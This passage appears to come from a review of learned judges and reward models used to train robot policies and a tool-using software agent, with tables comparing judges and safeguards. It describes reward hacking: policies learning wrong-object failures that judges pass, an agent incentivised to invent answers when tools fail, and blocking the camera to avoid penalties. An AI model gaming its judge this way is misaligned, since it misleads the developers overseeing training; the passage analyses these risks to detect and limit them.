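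The first experiment compared three kinds of score from Qwen2.5-VL, which was fine-tuned on the simulator's own labels to give a pass-or-fail verdict, a progress score between 0 and 1, or a grade from 1 to 5. Policies trained on the progress scores or the grades learned nearly as fast as those trained on the simulator's true success signal. The pass-or-fail verdicts worked much worse, possibly because a mistaken verdict reverses the whole reward, while a mistaken grade is usually close to the right one.

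Lee and colleagues then tested the grading judge at several stages of its training, along with the original model before any fine-tuning. They measured each version's error on new attempts and used its grades to train policies. The versions' accuracy correlated with the policies' performance at 0.83.

The correlation is strong, but every data point comes from one model learning to judge three simulated tasks. It shows that a half-trained judge is a worse source of rewards than a fully trained one, but not that a general benchmark can predict which of two different judges will train the better robot.

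### Two judges and a person on a real robot

The real-robot experiment used a WidowX arm and two tasks that were new to the policy and both judges. Training lasted 6,000 steps and each attempt took at most 70 steps, so each run had at least 86 attempts. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
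| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Policies trained on the person's rewards succeeded more often than those trained on RoboReward's, by 25 percentage points on the first task and 10 on the second. With only 20 trials for each policy, the 95% interval for the 25-point gap runs from about −4 to 54 points. The person's rewards also differed from the judges' in scale as well as accuracy, since the person gave 0 or 1 and the judges gave grades from 1 to 5.

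The gaps between the two judges, 40 and 35 points, are too large to be explained by chance in the trials alone, although repeating the training could produce different policies. Gemini's improvement on the drawer task, from 10% to 45%, is substantial, although Lee and colleagues call it minimal.

They also point out that RoboReward, which produced the better policies, had the lower error on RoboRewardBench. But this compares only two judges on two tasks. If accuracy had no effect on learning, the more accurate judge would still produce the better policies on both tasks a quarter of the time if the two results were independent, and up to half the time if they were correlated. A third judge would have made the test more informative. Qwen3-VL 8B, the model RoboReward was built on, was one candidate because its benchmark error was close to Gemini's.

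### Robometer against RoboReward

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared their judge, Robometer, with the smaller RoboReward model. They used DSRL to improve π0, a general-purpose robot policy. The judge provided the reward and determined when the robot had finished, so people only had to reset the scene.

| Task | Before training | RoboReward 4B | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl on the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
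| Put the corn in the pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that Robometer's success rate was 2.5 times RoboReward's. They averaged the ratios for the two tasks, which were about 1.5 on the first and 3.5 on the second. Robometer's and RoboReward's average success rates were 77.5% and 37.5% respectively, so Robometer's was about twice as high.

RoboReward often gave its top grade when the robot had picked up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt early, and training reinforced the mistake. In the two-stage task, a mistaken pass can also send the robot on to the lid before the corn is in the pot.

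These results fit the idea that judges that agree more closely with human raters train robots to perform better, because Robometer had also ranked attempts more accurately (a Kendall's tau of 0.64, against 0.50 for RoboReward). But Robometer scores progress at every frame and separately judges completion, whereas RoboReward was built to grade finished attempts, so some of the improvement could come from this difference in design.

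A cleaner test compared three versions of Robometer in LIBERO, another robot simulator. On new tasks, tau was 0.63 for a version trained only on progress labels, 0.74 for one also trained on comparisons, and 0.92 for one trained on failed attempts as well. Policies trained with the third version learned faster than those trained with the other two, and two to four times as fast as policies rewarded only for completing the task.

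The test covered two tasks, with five training runs for each policy. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues chose tasks that the robot could eventually learn from the completion reward alone, so the result shows faster learning but not a higher final success rate. Together with the Robomimic experiment, this result is fairly good evidence that improving a judge of a given design improves training. The evidence for comparing judges of different designs is much weaker.

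### Success and a bad habit can grow together

A rising success rate doesn't rule out the problem that RoboReward had with wrong objects. *CriticHack* (2026), as cited by Liang, Lin and colleagues, found that training a robot policy against a fixed, learned reward can increase both successes and wrong-object failures.

An agent's success rate and its rate of one kind of failure can both rise during training if other failures become less common. Suppose a robot initially succeeds in 10% of attempts, picks up the wrong object in 10%, and drops or misses the object in the rest. After training, it might succeed in 50% and pick up the wrong object in 40%. A developer who tracked only the success rate would see a large improvement but miss that the robot had learned to pick up the wrong object four times as often.

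The risk is greatest when the judge is the only source of reward. SOLE-R1, a 2026 judge that reasons about video, was designed to be used this way. When Liang, Lin and colleagues tested it, its final scores ranked attempts with a tau of 0.196, compared with 0.473 for Robometer. It caught about half of the moments when a robot lost progress, but only about 15% of its reports of lost progress were correct. These figures suggest that its reward would often fall when the robot had not lost progress, though they don't show how well a robot would learn from it.

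### A software agent trained on three verdicts

In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to find software tools, call them and answer a user's request. Another language model simulated the tools' responses during training. Qwen3-235B judged whether the answer completed the task, whether it reported the tools' results faithfully, and whether those results contained enough evidence. The reward counted a verdict of "partial" as a no.

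| The judge's findings | Reward for the answer |
|---|---|
| Complete, faithful and supported by enough evidence | 1.5 |
| Faithful, and either complete or supported by enough evidence, but not both | 0.5 |
| Enough evidence, but the answer misreports it | 0 |
| Not enough evidence, and the answer is incomplete, unfaithful or both | −0.5 |

This scheme gives an agent little reason to be honest when its tools have failed. If it reports the failure, it gets −0.5 because the answer is incomplete. If it invents an answer, it also gets −0.5 when the judge notices, but 0.5 when the judge accepts the answer as complete and faithful. The system runs the judge again before giving the 0.5, which makes a mistake less likely, but inventing an answer still never scores lower than admitting failure.

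Yue and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 100 trajectories. It agreed with the labels on completeness in 89% of cases, on faithfulness in 83% and on evidence in 81%. All three verdicts therefore matched on between 53% and 81% of the trajectories, depending on how often the errors occurred together. Yue and colleagues don't give the share of positive labels, so the false positive rate can't be calculated from these figures. They also call the 100 trajectories "gold" and don't present them as a sample of what the agent did during training, when it could have found new ways to mislead the judge.

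The full reward also included points for correct formatting, sound planning and using the expected tools. Yue and colleagues tested two ways of combining these parts: adding them up before comparing attempts at the same task, as in ordinary GRPO, or standardising each part separately before adding them up. GPT-4.1 judged success on ToolBench, a benchmark of 765 tool-use tasks, while a script scored the 50 tasks from API-Bank.

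| Training | ToolBench success (LLM judge) | API-Bank success (script) | API-Bank correct calls (script) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 31.9% | 20% | 43.5% |
| With reinforcement learning, parts added up | 47.0% | 14% | 52.7% |
| With reinforcement learning, parts standardised separately | 49.7% | 24% | 58.0% |

In the second row, success rose by 15 points on ToolBench, as scored by the LLM judge, and fell by 6 points on API-Bank, as scored by the script. We would expect this pattern if an agent learned to score well with judges without getting better at its tasks, but the evidence is weak. The fall on API-Bank amounts to three tasks out of 50, and the share of correct calls went up. More than half of the reinforcement-learning tasks came from ToolBench's training set and none from API-Bank, so a larger gain on ToolBench is unsurprising. Human labels on a sample of the ToolBench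 answers would show how much of the 15-point gain was real.

Yue and colleagues normally counted the planning reward only if the judge also gave the final answer a positive reward. When they removed this condition in another experiment, ToolBench success fell from 49.7% to 40.6%. They explain that a plan can be consistent and still leave out a tool the task requires. An agent rewarded for carrying out a plan it wrote itself can therefore earn that reward without solving the problem.

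### Filtering, choosing and reinforcement learning

A judge can improve an agent's results without providing a training reward. A developer can use it to filter recorded attempts before training on them, or to choose the best of several attempts at a task. Both uses limit how much harm a mistake can do. Suppose the judge overrates a kind of failure that makes up a share p of the attempts. Then:

share after keeping the top fraction k ≤ p ÷ k

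share after choosing the best of n ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of attempts fail this way, those failures can make up at most 10% of the data when the developer keeps the top tenth of attempts, and at most 4.9% of the results when the judge chooses the best of five. Reinforcement learning and repeated rounds of filtering and retraining have no such limit.

Liang, Lin and colleagues similarly argue that a judge needs to be more accurate when the agent optimises harder against its score. Several judges already filter attempts well. Fully completed attempts were about twice as common in the top tenth ranked by Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol as in a random sample. RoboReward rarely detects lost progress, so it may be good enough for filtering but not for rewarding a robot step by step.

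Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer and other methods to filter training data for a robot. Each method picked 100 clips for a given instruction from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot, and the researchers fine-tuned a policy on each set of clips. On two tasks, the policies trained on Robometer's clips succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as those trained with the best alternative. The other methods also picked mostly relevant clips, but more of their clips showed failed or clumsy attempts.

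*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompted judge with trained reward models for choosing among an agent's attempts. The agent was Llama 3 8B, and the nine tasks included web shopping, household simulations and text games. The environments scored the results, so the scores don't measure agreement with people.

| How the final attempt was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| One attempt, always taking the most likely next word | 52.7 |
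| Best of five, chosen by a prompted 8-billion-parameter model | 52.1 |
| Best of five, chosen by a reward model trained on final results | 54.7 |
| Best of five, chosen by a reward model trained on step values | 61.5 |

Xia and colleagues trained the most successful model on data from an agent that explored three of the tasks by branching out from many intermediate states. The model learned to predict each state's value, defined as the average final reward of the attempts that continued from it.

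The prompted judge may have been more useful than it appears in the table. The five attempts used random sampling, which can make each one worse than the single attempt in the first row. On a science game, the score fell from 48.5 to 29.3 with the prompted judge, but it also fell to 35.4 with the model trained on final results, so poor attempts are a likely cause. A random choice from the same five attempts would have been a fairer baseline. The judge was also a small model from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would choose.

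Another advantage of using a judge to choose among a policy's attempts is that the policy stays the same. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on web shopping, its score on a household simulation fell by 34 points. When they instead fine-tuned a reward model on web shopping and used it to choose among the original policy's attempts, the household score rose by 6 points.

Liang, Lin and colleagues cite a study in which using a poorly matched judge to choose among candidates sharply reduced a robot's success on deliberately difficult instructions. They also warn that a weak judge will look better than it is if most of the candidates are good.

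### Safeguards and their costs

Raising the score needed for a pass removes false positives only if the judge scores failures lower than successes. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested this by counting how many failures, such as moving the wrong object or wiping a table with an empty gripper, scored at least as high as the median successful attempt at the same task. Few did with Robometer and GPT-6.1 Sol, but half or more did with TOPReward and VLAC-8B. Setting the cut-off at that median would reject about half of all successes, and TOPReward and VLAC-8B would still pass at least half of these failures.

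The best cut-off also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose a stricter cut-off lowers the true positive rate from 0.80 to 0.60 and the false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.02. It costs 20 more good attempts out of every 100. In the equation that Rad and colleagues derived for GRPO, the speed of learning is proportional to J ÷ σ:

| Agent's success rate | J ÷ σ, original cut-off | J ÷ σ, stricter cut-off |
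|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.05 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.25 |

The stricter cut-off makes the weaker agent learn about 31% faster and the stronger agent about 11% slower. A developer could therefore start with a strict cut-off and loosen it as the agent improves, unless the agent has learned to fail in a way that the looser cut-off would pass.

Suppose two judges each pass 80% of successes and 10% of failures. If their mistakes are unrelated, requiring both to pass an attempt would accept 64% of successes and 1% of failures. If they always make the same mistakes, adding the second judge changes nothing. The BaitBench judges mostly disagreed with people on the same cases, so the benefit could be small in practice. Yue and colleagues had three models vote on which tools depend on each other, with a fourth to break ties, but used only one judge for the agent's answers. Their results therefore don't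 show whether a panel would have given better rewards.

A judge could abstain from scoring an attempt when it lacks the evidence. RARM, a 2026 reward model for robots, compares the robot's progress with a reference and withholds the reward when the match is uncertain. Liang, Lin and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether RARM's confidence in the match reflects what the camera shows. In their data, more than a third of the single-camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence, so a judge that abstains in such cases could leave many attempts unscored.

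Giving those attempts a reward of zero punishes successes that happened out of view. Leaving them out of training avoids this, but it also removes any penalty for blocking the camera.

Having people label every new attempt is practical only for short training runs. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, this gave the highest success rates but took at least 86 judgements per task. Yue and colleagues' training involved 262,144 attempts, from two passes through 16,384 tasks with eight attempts at each task per pass.

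Checking a sample takes much less work. Suppose the judge's false positive rate rises from 10% to 23% during training, as in the earlier example of a policy that learns to write convincing reports. If people labelled enough attempts to find 100 failures at each of two points, the rise would be about 2.5 standard errors, enough to notice. If the agent fails half the time, each check would require about 200 labels. Eight checks would require 1,600 labels, or 0.6% of all the attempts in a run the size of ParaAgent's. At five minutes per label, they would take about 133 hours. Labelling only the attempts that the judge passed would save time and still reveal new false positives, but it would miss successes that the judge wrongly rejected.

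Developers can also retrain the judge on new labels. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 successful and failed robot attempts, which raised its tau on that dataset from 0.44 to about 0.80. This shows that a judge can adapt to new tasks. But the RoboFAC attempts didn't come from a policy that was learning from Robometer's scores, so the test doesn't show whether retraining can correct a judge's mistakes as fast as an agent finds them.
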